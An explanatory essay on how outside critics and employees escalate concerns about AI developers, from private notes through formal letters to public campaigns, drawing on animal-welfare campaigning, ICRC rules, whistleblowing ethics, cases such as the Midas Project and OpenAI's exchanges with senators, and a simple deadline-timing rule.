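# Escalating from private concern to public criticism of AI developers

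## The steps between a private note and an open letter

Critics of an AI developer escalate when they raise a concern in private and then, if the developer does not respond, take it to the public in stages. Most such disputes involve frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A critic who plans the stages in advance has an escalation ladder, a series of steps that are each more public or more damaging to the company than the last.

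Employees who criticize a developer know the most about what it is doing, but it can fire them. Outside researchers can test released models or compare a company's conduct with its published safety policies. Advocacy groups have supporters and some experience getting newspapers interested. A developer that receives a letter from a legislator has to consider the possibility of hearings and bills. Critics' requests range from an answer to a question, such as whether anyone tested a model for misuse before release, to a halt to all training of bigger models. More moderate requests include publishing test results or writing down a safety policy and following it.

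If the critic is wrong, a private note lets a staff member explain the mistake in one email before anybody is embarrassed. It also lets the company change course without seeming to have lost a fight. Sympathetic employees can make the critic's case in meetings that no outsider attends, which gets harder once their colleagues regard the critic as an enemy. A critic who starts in private can still take any later step, but a frank conversation is much harder to get after a public accusation. The drawback is that a company can ignore a private note with almost no consequences.

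The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit), for example by resigning or buying elsewhere, or try to change it (voice) by complaining, petitioning or protesting. The possibility of leaving gives a complaint weight, but where leaving is easy, the people who would complain best are often the first to go. Every step on an escalation ladder is a form of voice. An engineer who resigns and publicly explains why uses both exit and voice, whereas an outsider who was never a customer cannot threaten to leave and depends much more on publicity.

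### Six steps

A step's place on the ladder depends on who can read or hear the criticism, not on its tone. A courteous blog post is public criticism, even though it is milder than a furious private email to a researcher.

An informal note to staff is a message or conversation with people inside the company that calls for no official reply. It could be an email to a researcher, a chat at a conference, or comments on a shared document. The people who receive it may understand the problem well but have no authority to fix it.

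A formal letter goes to someone who can grant the critic's request, usually the chief executive or the board. It is signed and dated, and it sets out the concern, the evidence and the request. It usually also gives a deadline, after which the critic will take the next step. The letter remains private, but once the company's leaders receive it, they cannot credibly claim that nobody told them about the concern.

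A critic can privately take the concern to someone outside the company's management whose opinion the company values, such as an investor, a large customer or a government official. The critic gives up some control by doing this, because the third party may talk to others or make a different demand.

A critic can announce publicly that they have made a private complaint without revealing its substance. The notice names the developer and gives the date of the complaint, and perhaps the date an answer is due. Few critics of AI companies think of this as a separate step, but it has older precedents. The International Committee of the Red Cross has written rules that provide for it, and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, publishes early notices of this kind.

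A public post sets out the complaint where anyone can read it, in a blog, a newspaper article or a social media thread. The critic may sign it or stay anonymous.

A coordinated open letter is a public text that several people or organisations agree on, sign and release together. Organisers draft it and recruit signers in private, often over weeks, and the developer may hear about the letter before receiving it.

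| Step | Audience | Can the critic undo it? | Cost to the critic | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal note to staff | One or a few employees | Yes, by dropping the matter | Little time; for an employee, perhaps a name as a complainer | Almost nothing |
| Formal letter to executives or the board | People who can grant the ask | Mostly; the company keeps its copy | Days of documentation; for an employee, a risk of retaliation such as dismissal | Staff and legal time; a record that leaders knew |
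| Discreet approach to a third party | An investor, customer, partner or official | Partly; the third party still knows | A favour spent; distrust if the developer finds out | Awkward questions from someone it needs |
| Public notice of a private complaint | Everyone, but without the details | No, though a later notice can report a settlement | Some lost goodwill; pressure to follow through | Press enquiries and speculation |
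| Public post | Everyone | No; the critic can correct it, but copies remain | Reputation if the facts are wrong; legal risk; often the loss of easy access | Bad publicity, and a choice between answering and visible silence |
| Coordinated open letter | Everyone, including the signers' own circles | No; a signer can only withdraw a name | Weeks of organising; compromises over wording | A complaint that is harder to put down to one person's grievance |

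The order in the table is the usual one, but there are exceptions. A phone call from a major investor can hurt a company more than a blog post that a few hundred people read. An employee may risk more by signing a letter to the board than by posting anonymously. Critics also don't have to begin with a note to staff or use all six steps.

### A hard case: Soares and Altman

An exchange from early 2023 does not fit these definitions neatly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was drafting a blog post called "Planning for AGI and beyond", on how the company meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans). He shared the draft with Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers expect advanced AI built with the current approach to end in disaster. Soares left comments throughout, often simply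 agreeing but sometimes raising basic objections in mild language.

After OpenAI published the post, Soares published his comments alongside Altman's draft and the final text. He also added blunter versions of many of his points. In his private comments he had simply approved of one passage about growing caution, but he now added that OpenAI looked likely to get everyone killed. He redacted some passages of the draft at Altman's request, since he did not want to spread someone's private drafts across the internet just because he had been allowed to read them.

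The final text differs from the draft in places where Soares had objected. He had complained that work on making AI more capable was far outpacing work on making it safe, and the published version gained a sentence on the importance of raising the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. A sentence referring back to OpenAI's approach to alignment research was cut after Soares wrote that the approach basically would not work. The draft also promised a change of plans if the risks of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. Soares found this too vague and asked for more detail, and Altman added three words, "around continuous deployment". It is uncertain whether the comments caused any of these edits, as Altman may well have had other readers. Soares thought Altman had changed the wording to make room for more opinions but had not changed his mind on the main disagreements.

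Soares's comments count as an informal note rather than a formal letter, even though they went to the chief executive, because they didn't ask for an official answer or set a deadline. They became a public post when they were published, since anyone could then read them, despite the friendly tone and the considerable praise for OpenAI that Soares left in.

It is less clear that the move from one to the other was escalation. Altman had invited the criticism and had refused nothing, since Soares had only suggested changes to a text. Soares did have a reason for going further. He had hoped to start a back-and-forth and had failed, partly, he guessed, because so much agreement made his disagreements look minor. That disappointment is a much weaker trigger (the condition that justifies moving to the next step) than a refusal or a missed deadline. The redactions also gave the criticised party a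 say in what appeared, which brings the episode close to coordinated disclosure, the security practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it later by agreement or at a deadline. Soares took two of the steps but, as far as his account shows, had not planned a sequence. The definitions still cover what he did, because they depend on a message's audience and form rather than its motive. The case also suggests that critics can make going public easier by publishing their own words and letting the other side decide about its own.

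### Where the staged method came from

In deliberate escalation, a campaigner asks politely first and has public steps ready in case of refusal. This approach owes much to animal welfare campaigning. The evidence in this part all comes from that field and concerns food companies, museums and cosmetics firms. How far it applies to AI developers depends on conditions discussed below.

Henry Spira, a New York schoolteacher and former journalist, worked out the pattern in the 1970s. His first target was a series of experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History. Museum officials refused to talk, so Spira's group ran advertisements and held weekly demonstrations for more than a year. The museum dismantled the laboratory after about 18 months. In later campaigns, Spira normally began by writing to ask for a meeting, often mentioning that advertisements or protests would follow if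 the company did not cooperate. He might then buy shares so that he could speak to executives at a shareholders' meeting. If a company gave in, he stopped the publicity, thanked it in public and did not start a new campaign against it. Animal People's *Strategies for Activists from the Campaign Files of Henry Spira* (1997) reprints his nine-point blueprint, in which he advises activists to seek dialogue and offer realistic alternatives and, if the target stays unresponsive, to "prepare an escalating public awareness campaign".

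Larger organisations made this routine. In a 2014 interview with Animal Charity Evaluators, Josh Balk described the procedure at the Humane Society of the United States (HSUS). The society emailed a company and asked to meet. If the company hesitated, HSUS talked to other shareholders, had friends of the executives bring the subject up, or filed shareholder resolutions, for which about $3,000 of stock was usually enough. The society was in talks with around 100 food companies at a time, and reaching agreement took from several weeks to several years. Balk counted only four larger campaigns in ten years, and the society had launched no public campaign over gestation crates, the narrow stalls that hold pregnant sows.

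The Humane League, a separate and more combative group, was more willing to go public. According to a talk from the group, EA Global's *Corporate reform for animals* (2018), other organisations did the friendlier outreach, while the League opened discussions with companies and launched a campaign when those discussions produced no commitment. Its co-founder Aaron Ross had started with confrontation before adopting the staged method. Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), which summarises a history by Shane Hamilton of the University of York, describes how Ross and others concluded that confrontation was not enough and learned to put on a suit and meet executives.

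Schiønning, a co-founder of the campaign group Anima International, describes a case that shows how far campaigners can escalate a dispute before going public. A large retailer had promised to stop selling eggs from caged hens, then quietly narrowed the promise. The campaigners proposed a meeting in writing six times over a short period, and the retailer dodged each request. They then compiled a long document of their past public praise for the company and pointed out how the breach would look beside it if it became known. Meanwhile, they and a partner organisation appealed to the company's global headquarters. After around nine months of correspondence, with 42 messages in the main thread, the retailer restored the original promise and agreed to publish a joint update. Schiønning does not name the retailer, so the account rests on the campaigner's word, but in it a formal complaint and an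 appeal to headquarters achieved what many groups would have sought through a public campaign.

### The campaigners' record

In the ten years to 2023, advocates won about 3,000 new corporate animal welfare policies. Almost 1,000 companies had gone cage-free as promised, 88% of those whose pledges were due by the end of 2022. Nearly everyone who counts these victories ran or funded the campaigns. Both figures come from Lewis Bollard, who directed farm animal grants at Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, Bollard (2017) wrote that Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the American campaigns, with $3 million in grants. The other regular source is the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that The Humane League founded in 2016 to run cage-free campaigns worldwide. Sarfas, in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate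 Jumps to 92%*, gives the alliance's newer figure, which covers pledges due by 2024.

That does not make the numbers false, and the same people have been frank about failures. But the follow-through rates cover only pledges with early deadlines, and most companies had set theirs for 2025. In June of that year, *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) reported that over 2,700 companies had pledged and over 1,400 had finished, and that Walmart, Kroger and Target were among those backing out. Some companies had stopped publishing updates, and others had quietly removed the pledge to reach 100%. A rate that counts companies also gives a small chain the same weight as Walmart, so it will overstate the campaigns' success when the biggest buyers default.

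Reports since the deadline are mixed. The Humane League (2026) found that most American food manufacturers whose deadlines had passed had kept their pledges. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* confirms that the supermarket chain missed its deadline. Compliance looks much worse in Asia. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from the campaigners' side, lists ten multinationals that had promised to be cage-free worldwide by 2025, none of which had confirmed doing so in Asia by early November 2026. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels complied, compared with 0% in Greater China. Unilever has announced that it will drop the worldwide goal.

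Government statistics offer a partial check on the pledge counts. Bollard and Buckland cite US Department of Agriculture figures showing that the cage-free share of American hens rose from about 13% to 45% in a decade. The campaigns cannot be credited with all of that increase, because ten American states have restricted battery cages or the sale of caged eggs. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that such laws may also explain part of the rise in corporate commitments.

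Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* lists conditions under which corporate outreach probably works best: a concentrated market whose firms compete on reputation, a target that is a large consumer brand, a public that already cares, and a request that is simple and easy to audit. Frontier AI developers fit the market description fairly well, and several are household names, but safety requests are harder to audit. An auditor can establish whether an egg came from a caged hen, while experts disagree about whether a developer has tested a model adequately for dangerous abilities, and outsiders often lack the access to judge. Critics of AI developers can directly copy the sequence of private request, pressure through third parties and public campaign, but the 88% follow-through rate on eggs is a poor guide to how often an AI company would keep a safety promise.

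### The Midas Project and Cognition

Tyler Johnston modelled the Midas Project on The Humane League, where he had worked. The Midas Project is an American non-profit that campaigns for AI companies to regulate themselves more strictly. In 2024 it launched its first major campaign, against Cognition, a start-up then valued at $2 billion. Cognition's product, Devin, is a coding agent that browses the web, writes programs and runs them with little supervision. In its launch post, the Midas Project asked Cognition to publish a commitment to test Devin for dangerous uses and behaviour, which it called an industry-standard, evaluation-based safety policy. Johnston wrote that nearly all the leading AI companies had released or announced such a policy, and that Cognition had published nothing about safety.

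The group first emailed Cognition privately to ask about risk assessment and got no reply. The launch post mentions no formal letter, deadline or approach to Cognition's investors or customers, so the campaign seems to have gone straight from an informal note to public action, with a petition, social media posts, and volunteers who emailed and called people with a stake in the company. This involved much less private contact than Schiønning's nine months of correspondence, but Schiønning also had years of goodwill with the retailer and a broken promise to point to, which a new organisation lacks when a company ignores its emails.

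Johnston chose Cognition partly because he thought it was building a risky product, was far behind others on safety, and was too small to ignore a campaign. Animal groups had grown the same way, starting with local restaurants that served foie gras and working up to McDonald's. One reader of the launch post objected that Cognition mostly builds on models that other companies train, so the campaign did not address the main source of danger. Johnston largely agreed about the source, but said the frontier developers were too big to be the first target. Another reader doubted that consumer pressure could reach a company that sells to businesses, and thought AI firms would worry more about losing staff and about regulation. Johnston replied that caterers who supply hospitals and universities had been among the easiest companies for the animal movement to win over, because losing a single contract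 costs them so much.

The campaign achieved little. In a later appeal for funds, The Midas Project reported that Cognition had responded by releasing an acceptable use policy, and Johnston conceded that the first campaign left the group with a weak track record. The campaign had asked for an evaluation policy, which would have placed duties on Cognition itself. Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), the current version, instead sets rules for users of its products and warns that the company may monitor them. Software companies commonly publish such rules, so Cognition might have written some without any campaign.

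Johnston thought the group did not yet have the reputation to move such companies. He suspected that campaigners need a critical mass before a company takes the threat to its reputation seriously. The Midas Project had by then spent less than $25,000, and Johnston was its only full-time employee. His explanation is plausible, but a simpler one fits equally well. A company gives in when holding out would hurt it more than giving in, and Cognition had little to lose. Its customers did not visibly leave. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) announced over $1 billion in new investment at a valuation of $26 billion, thirteen times the company's value when Johnston judged it small enough to be moved.

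## What should trigger the next step

The Midas Project considered an unanswered email reason enough to start a public campaign, while Schiønning's group kept writing to the retailer for nine months. Either choice could be right, depending on what counts as a failed private approach. A critic who waits until after a rude reply to consider that question will probably judge it badly. Humanitarian organisations and business ethicists have set out criteria in advance that critics of AI developers can adapt.

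### The Red Cross guidelines

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners and helps civilians in wartime, and its delegates sometimes see abuses unknown to the public. Its *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), which replaced a shorter 1981 version, contains the most explicit published rule on when to speak publicly. The ICRC published the guidelines partly so that governments and armed groups could predict its behaviour.

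The ICRC always begins with confidential talks with whoever is responsible for the violation. Confidentiality gets its delegates into prisons and lets officials talk frankly without turning the matter into a political fight. The ICRC expects the other side to keep the talks secret too, and forbids anyone to publish even part of its reports on prison visits. It stays silent only if the authorities commit themselves to taking account of its recommendations and the talks do some good for the people affected.

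If the talks fail, the ICRC may discreetly approach a third party with influence over the offender. This is usually another government, since every state that joined the Geneva Conventions promised to "ensure respect" for them, but it can be a regional organisation or an individual. The ICRC shares only as much confidential information as it must, and only with people it trusts not to disclose it.

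The next step is a public statement that the talks are going badly. The ICRC may mention the problem in general terms, but it doesn't give a legal verdict, details of the suffering or its recommendations. It hopes the statement will push the authorities to take the talks more seriously. It also wants to protect its credibility, which would suffer if outsiders read its silence as approval.

Public condemnation comes last. Here the ICRC declares that particular acts by a party to the conflict break the law. It may do so only if all of these conditions hold:

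1. The violations are major, and they have happened repeatedly or are likely to happen again.
2. Delegates saw the violations themselves, or reliable and verifiable sources establish that they happened and how far they went.
3. Confidential talks, and any approaches to third parties, have failed to stop the violations.
4. Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened, in the long term as well as the short term.

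The ICRC normally tries every other reasonable means before condemning anyone. It makes exceptions when the violation is clearly a deliberate policy, or when it cannot reach the authorities and is convinced that only public pressure will help. These exceptions fit slightly awkwardly with the rest of the text, which also requires all four conditions to hold in every case, including the failure of private efforts. The natural reading is that either situation counts as a failure of private efforts, so the ICRC need not make private appeals it expects to fail. It still needs good evidence and a serious violation, and publicity must still help the victims. Even after going public, it tries to return to confidential talks as soon as it can.

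These rules come from war zones and transfer only partly to AI developers. The ICRC is patient because prisoners may suffer if a government expels its delegates. Few critics of AI companies have access that anyone's safety depends on, so they have less reason to wait. But the ICRC can cite treaties that governments have signed, while an AI critic often has only a company's own voluntary promises to cite.

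### De George's criteria and their critics

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a comparable rule for employees who want to expose their employer. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a page from an engineering ethics course, lists the rule's five criteria. On the usual reading, three of them together make whistleblowing permissible. The organisation's product or policy must threaten serious and considerable harm to the public. The employee must have reported the threat to her immediate superior and concluded that the superior will not act effectively. She must also have used the other internal procedures, as far as is reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety.

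She has a duty to blow the whistle only if she also has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and good reason to think that speaking out will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains that the chance of success matters because colleagues often treat whistleblowers badly, and morality does not usually require people to make huge sacrifices for others, least of all when the sacrifice is unlikely to work.

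The ICRC is stricter than De George: it may not condemn anyone without reliable evidence and a likely benefit to the victims, whereas he would permit an employee to speak without either. His leniency makes sense for a report to a regulator, who can investigate before anyone's reputation suffers, but less sense for a public accusation, which does damage immediately and may never be investigated. Critics of AI developers would therefore do better to use the ICRC's standard for the public steps of escalation.

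The best-known objections to De George come from the philosopher Michael Davis, whose *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) argued that the standard theory conflicts with so much of what we know about whistleblowers that it has too many exceptions to hold as a rule. The theory rests on a duty to prevent harm, which people usually take to require only modest sacrifice, yet whistleblowers often lose their careers (the paradox of burden). Some expose lies or fraud that endanger nobody (the paradox of missing harm), and many fail to prevent any harm. Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets and testified to the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster. His testimony came too late to save the crew, but he is still one of the classic whistleblowers.

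Davis therefore based the duty on complicity. An employee must speak if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. She does not have to expect success. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the theory, oddly, covers only people who still work at the firm, so it excludes Edward Snowden and Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. *On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) defends De George and argues that the paradoxes rest on misreadings of the theory or of the famous cases. Kline's main complaint is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers even when a company loses jobs and shareholder value as a result of the revelations. That protection is easy to understand if whistleblowing prevents harm to the public.

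Davis's theory may describe what an engineer at a frontier developer feels when she is asked to sign a report she believes is false. It doesn't apply to outside researchers or advocacy groups, who were never complicit, so a rule for every step of escalation has to be based on preventing harm. That rule should still account for the paradox of failure, because most critics who wait until they are confident of success will never speak.

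Other philosophers doubt that whistleblowing needs special justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one view on which a job is simply an exchange of labour for money, so employees have no loyalty to their firm that they could betray. Outsiders clearly owe a developer no loyalty, but they still have the practical reasons for trying private steps first, such as the chance that they are wrong.

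### Four premises for AI developers

The two sets of rules overlap enough to give a critic four conditions for taking a public step: the conduct is serious, the evidence is reliable, private efforts have failed, and publicity is likely to help the people at risk. A critic can email a researcher without meeting any of these conditions, since asking a question is harmless. The conditions matter more as the steps become harder to undo.

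Seriousness is difficult to establish because critics disagree so widely about AI. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone can call almost any product launch a grave danger, while someone who thinks the danger is science fiction will dismiss nearly every concern. Critics can avoid much of this problem by complaining about conduct that would trouble people who don't share their forecasts, such as a broken safety promise or a false test result. The ICRC's requirement that violations be repeated, or likely to be, should not apply when harm would be irreversible. A company that publishes a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot take them back, so a single release is enough to justify the next step.

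Critics can narrow an accusation to fit their evidence, which helps answer outsiders who object that a demand for reliable evidence rewards secrecy. The developer holds the test results and internal emails, so the less it discloses, the less anyone can prove. But an outsider who cannot show that a model is unsafe may still be able to show that the developer promised test results and has not published them, or that it refused to answer a question about them. Such a complaint is less dramatic, but the company will find it much harder to deny. The ICRC does something similar when it criticises the quality of a dialogue without describing the violations.

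A company can always offer another meeting, so a critic who waits for private efforts to fail may wait indefinitely. Delay usually benefits the developer, which can release the model while the talks continue. De George's wording allows for this, since he asks for only as many internal steps as the danger makes reasonable, and the ICRC's exceptions apply here too. If a chief executive has approved the practice and defended it at length, further emails to junior staff serve little purpose. In ordinary cases, the critic can announce a deadline in advance to avoid having to guess when talks have failed.

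The philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola see whistleblowing as part of an organisation's normal way of correcting itself, which would make internal reporting the obvious first resort. Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, replied that this works only where the organisation is already transparent and the wrongdoing is a one-off. An employee can ask what happened to the last few people who used the company's reporting channel. If nobody will say, that is a reason to spend less time on that channel.

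*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known whistleblowing cases from other fields between 1978 and 2020, most often intelligence and energy. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. The cases show that people do escalate in roughly the order De George recommends, but they can't show how often private reports work, because the sample comes from lists of famous whistleblowers, which leave out problems that a manager quietly fixed after one conversation. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, which leaves time for several rounds of complaint, whereas an AI developer may replace the model in question within months.

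Nobody can reliably predict whether publicity will help, and Boisjoly's case suggests that even admirable disclosures may come too late. If the premise required critics to be confident of success, most of them would have to stay silent. It is fairer to compare publicity with the realistic alternative, which by this point is more of the private talks that have already achieved nothing. Publicity meets the premise if it is somewhat more promising than that. Critics should also count slower benefits, such as giving regulators a record to work from, just as the ICRC counts victims' long-term interests. The premise still excludes some disclosures, such as publishing a working method for getting a model to help with a biological attack, because this may endanger everyone else as well as embarrass the company.

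### Four constructed cases

The following cases are invented.

A developer has promised to publish a safety report with each major model, but it released one two months ago and no report has appeared. The evidence is very strong because anyone can check both the promise and the missing report. The breach is moderately serious because outsiders rely on the report to judge the model. The critic has not yet raised the problem privately, so they should write to the safety team, ask when the report is coming and give a date for the answer. Someone may reply that it will be out on Friday. If the date passes without a report or a good explanation, a short public post is justified, and there is little reason to spend months on more letters first. The post has a decent chance of working because the company has probably done most of the tests already.

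Suppose an outside researcher thinks a developer's main approach to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) will not work. The developer has heard the researcher's arguments and disagrees. The stakes may be enormous, but unlike in the other cases, the concern rests on arguments rather than facts about the developer's conduct. This does not meet the trigger for escalation, because the developer has not broken a promise or hidden anything, and disagreeing is different from refusing a request. The researcher can still publish the arguments at any time, as Soares did with his comments on Altman's draft, but should present them as one side of a debate and not suggest that the developer stonewalled them.

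The hardest case involves an employee who believes that her company misreported a test. She saw a result in which the model completed 30% of a set of dangerous tasks, but the published report gives 12%. Falsifying the figure would be very serious, but the two numbers may come from different versions of the model, or the team may have found that its scoring was too generous. She should ask the person who ran the test before she accuses anyone, and keep a record of the answer wherever company rules and the law allow. If the explanation doesn't hold up, she can go to senior management or the board. If she then learns that executives chose the lower figure knowing it was wrong, the ICRC's exception for deliberate policy applies, and she does not need to keep appealing to them. A regulator is usually a better next stop than a newspaper, because regulators can demand the underlying data and the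 law often protects public disclosure only under narrower conditions. Davis would add that staying silent makes her part of the deception if she helped to write the report.

In the last case, an advocacy group asks a developer to let outside experts test its models before release. The company replies warmly within days and arranges a call. Three more friendly calls follow over eight months, but nothing changes. The group should judge the talks by the ICRC's test, which is whether they improve anything for the people affected, rather than by the number of meetings. It should ask for a yes or no by a fixed date. If it gets another friendly call instead, it can follow the model of the ICRC's statement about the quality of the dialogue. It can announce that it has asked for outside testing since the spring and has not received a decision, without quoting anything that staff told it in confidence.

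### Silence, refusal and replies that miss the question

Critics often call any disappointing response a refusal, which is a mistake, because different responses justify different next moves.

| Response | What the critic learns | Reasonable next move |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Very little; the message may have gone to the wrong person or into a spam folder | Write once more, to someone with authority, and give a deadline |
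| Refusal | The company understood the ask and will not grant it; its reasons may reveal a mistake by the critic | Check the reasons, then take the next step if they fail |
| Partial concession | The company will move on some points | Acknowledge the change, say exactly what remains, and set a new date |
| A reply that avoids the question | Someone had time to write but did not commit the company | Ask again in a form that allows only a yes, a no or a number |

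A partial concession deserves some patience. If a critic attacks a company the day after it makes one, its staff will conclude that concessions gain them nothing. Evasive replies are harder to spot because they are often long and courteous, and every sentence may be accurate.

A 2024 exchange between five senators and OpenAI contains both a partial concession and an evasive answer. Reporters had revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned. On 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators sent Altman twelve questions, with a deadline of 13 August (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether it would remove any other terms that could punish employees for speaking out, such as the power to exclude them from tender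 offers, the organised sales at which staff of a private company can sell their shares.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July, well before the deadline. NDTV reported that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements except in specific cases, which was a real but partial concession. On the other terms, OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whatever agreements people had signed. The senators had asked about something else, and the reply did not rule out that an employee could keep every share but be unable to sell any of them. Whoever drafted the reply may have reused a statement the company had already made to its staff, but a critic does not have to work out the motive. A critic only needs to compare the question with the answer and check whether a reader could tell if the answer was yes or no.

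Other members of Congress pressed OpenAI further. Senator Charles Grassley's staff had already asked the company for records on 19 and 29 July. Grassley (2024) then wrote to OpenAI, asking, among other things, how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and set a deadline of 15 August. A week after Kwon's reply, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan questioned its claims one by one (Warren and Trahan, 2024). OpenAI had mentioned an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns, so they asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether anyone who used it had been punished. OpenAI had also cited its employee handbook, so they requested every version since January 2022 and asked whether the handbook or an employment agreement would prevail if the two conflicted. They asked for answers by 22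 August.

Asking for documents and numbers is a good way to follow up a vague reply, and anyone can do it. An advocacy group cannot threaten a hearing, though, so it should expect slower and less detailed answers than members of Congress get. Some groups do get written replies. OpenAI (2026) answered questions about its military work in a letter that Amnesty International published in June. OpenAI said its staff embedded with the US Department of War would provide oversight, and that the company would work with the department to remedy any prohibited uses it identified. A critic who receives an assurance like this could ask which violations would lead the company to withdraw its model, and who would decide.

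### An error in a press release

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In February 2024 she organised a protest at OpenAI. The company had recently deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, which sets the rules for customers of its public services. News then followed that it would work with the Pentagon. In her press release, Elmore wrote that OpenAI had changed its charter. This was false, and it was a much graver accusation because the charter is the company's guiding document. By her account, she had quoted the charter early in the draft and then started calling both documents "the charter", and her volunteer proofreaders missed the mistake.

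When Elmore noticed the wrong word, she spent hours tracking down every copy, added a note to the corrected versions and told the protesters' group chat. The corrected text still described the Pentagon as a client without explaining that the announced work consisted of open-source cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. One participant argued publicly that readers would assume OpenAI was helping to build weapons, and that some people had come to the protest believing this. Elmore denied intending to mislead anyone. In *I made a mistake*, a later discussion thread, she explained that she had panicked, rushed to fix the word and not thought about what else needed correcting.

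If Elmore had made the same mistake in a private letter, it would have led to one embarrassing reply from OpenAI. Because she made it in public, it took up hours just before the protest, and afterwards her own allies argued about her honesty instead of discussing the company's conduct. This is one person's experience, and the protest still went ahead, but it suggests that the evidence premise should cover the impression a text leaves as well as the truth of each sentence. Elmore later observed that her proofreaders knew the subject too well to see how a newcomer would read the release. A friend who had never heard of the dispute could have caught the missing context, and OpenAI's press office would probably have caught the wrong document if she had sent it the factual claims a few days earlier.

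## How long to wait for an answer

A critic who sets a deadline too early may lose a private fix that staff were about to deliver, but waiting too long lets the problem keep doing damage. A simple rule for balancing these risks is to wait another week as long as the chance of a private fix in that week, multiplied by the added value of fixing the problem privately, exceeds the harm done by a week's delay.

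### The rule in numbers

If p is the chance, V the added value and c the weekly harm, the critic waits as long as p is greater than c/V. The added value is how much more a private fix is worth than what the critic expects to get by going public now. It includes the goodwill that survives a quiet settlement and the embarrassment the critic avoids if the complaint turns out to be wrong. V and c can be measured in any shared unit, since only their ratio matters.

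Suppose V is 20 and c is 1.5, so the threshold is 7.5%. Suppose also that a letter has a 20% chance of producing a fix in its first week, and that each week of silence cuts the chance by a quarter.

| Week | Chance of a private fix | Expected gain from waiting | Harm from waiting | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 15% | 3.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 11.3% | 2.3 | 1.5 | Yes |
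| 4 | 8.4% | 1.7 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 5 | 6.3% | 1.3 | 1.5 | No |

The critic waits four weeks and then goes public. If the weekly harm were 2.5, the threshold would rise to 12.5% and the critic would wait two weeks.

Nobody can measure these quantities in a real dispute, but a critic can estimate the ratio by asking how long a delay they would accept in exchange for a guaranteed private fix. In the example, the answer is about 13 weeks. Someone who would accept only two weeks should go public as soon as the weekly chance drops below 50%.

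Applying the rule one week at a time can mislead. Suppose the chance is 2% in each of the next three weeks and 60% in the fourth, when the company's board meets. Under the rule, the critic should go public at once, because the expected gain from waiting a week is only 0.4 (2% of 20), which is less than the expected harm. But over all four weeks, the expected gain is about 12.5 and the expected harm about 5.8, so waiting is clearly better. Critics therefore benefit from asking a company when it will decide. If the company gives a date, the critic should compare gain and harm over the whole wait rather than week by week.

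### Deadlines and release dates

A critic can make a fix more likely by announcing a deadline. A developer loses almost nothing by putting a complaint off for another week unless doing so would miss an announced deadline. Suppose the chance of a fix without a deadline is 3% a week. Four weeks of waiting would then produce a fix only about 11% of the time, and waiting would be a mistake. If a four-week deadline raises the chance over the whole period to 50%, the expected gain from waiting is 10 and the harm is at most 6, so waiting is worthwhile.

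A deadline works only if the developer believes the critic will go public when it passes. Giving every company the same amount of time helps make that threat believable. If the date passes and the critic does not go public, the chance of a fix probably falls back to where it was before the deadline was set, or lower.

The weekly harm is rarely constant with AI developers, because much of the danger arrives on the day a company releases a model. Suppose a critic thinks an unreleased model needs another round of tests and learns that the release is 20 days away. Waiting does almost no harm before that day and a great deal after it. A standard period of 90 days, or even 30, would end too late to change the decision to release, so the critic should count back from the release date. If public pressure needs at least a week to have any effect, the deadline can fall no later than day 13, and the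 critic has to send the letter now. Counting back matters most when the company plans to publish the model's weights.

Release dates are often secret, and they change. A critic can set a deadline of, for example, 30 days or the model's release, whichever comes first, and ask the company when it expects to release the model. A company that declines to answer has still had fair warning that the critic may publish before the 30 days are up.

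### Project Zero's ninety days

The best-documented deadlines come from software security. Google's Project Zero reports the flaws it finds to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. Every first report includes a notice that the bug has a 90-day deadline and that the report will become public when the time runs out (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025).

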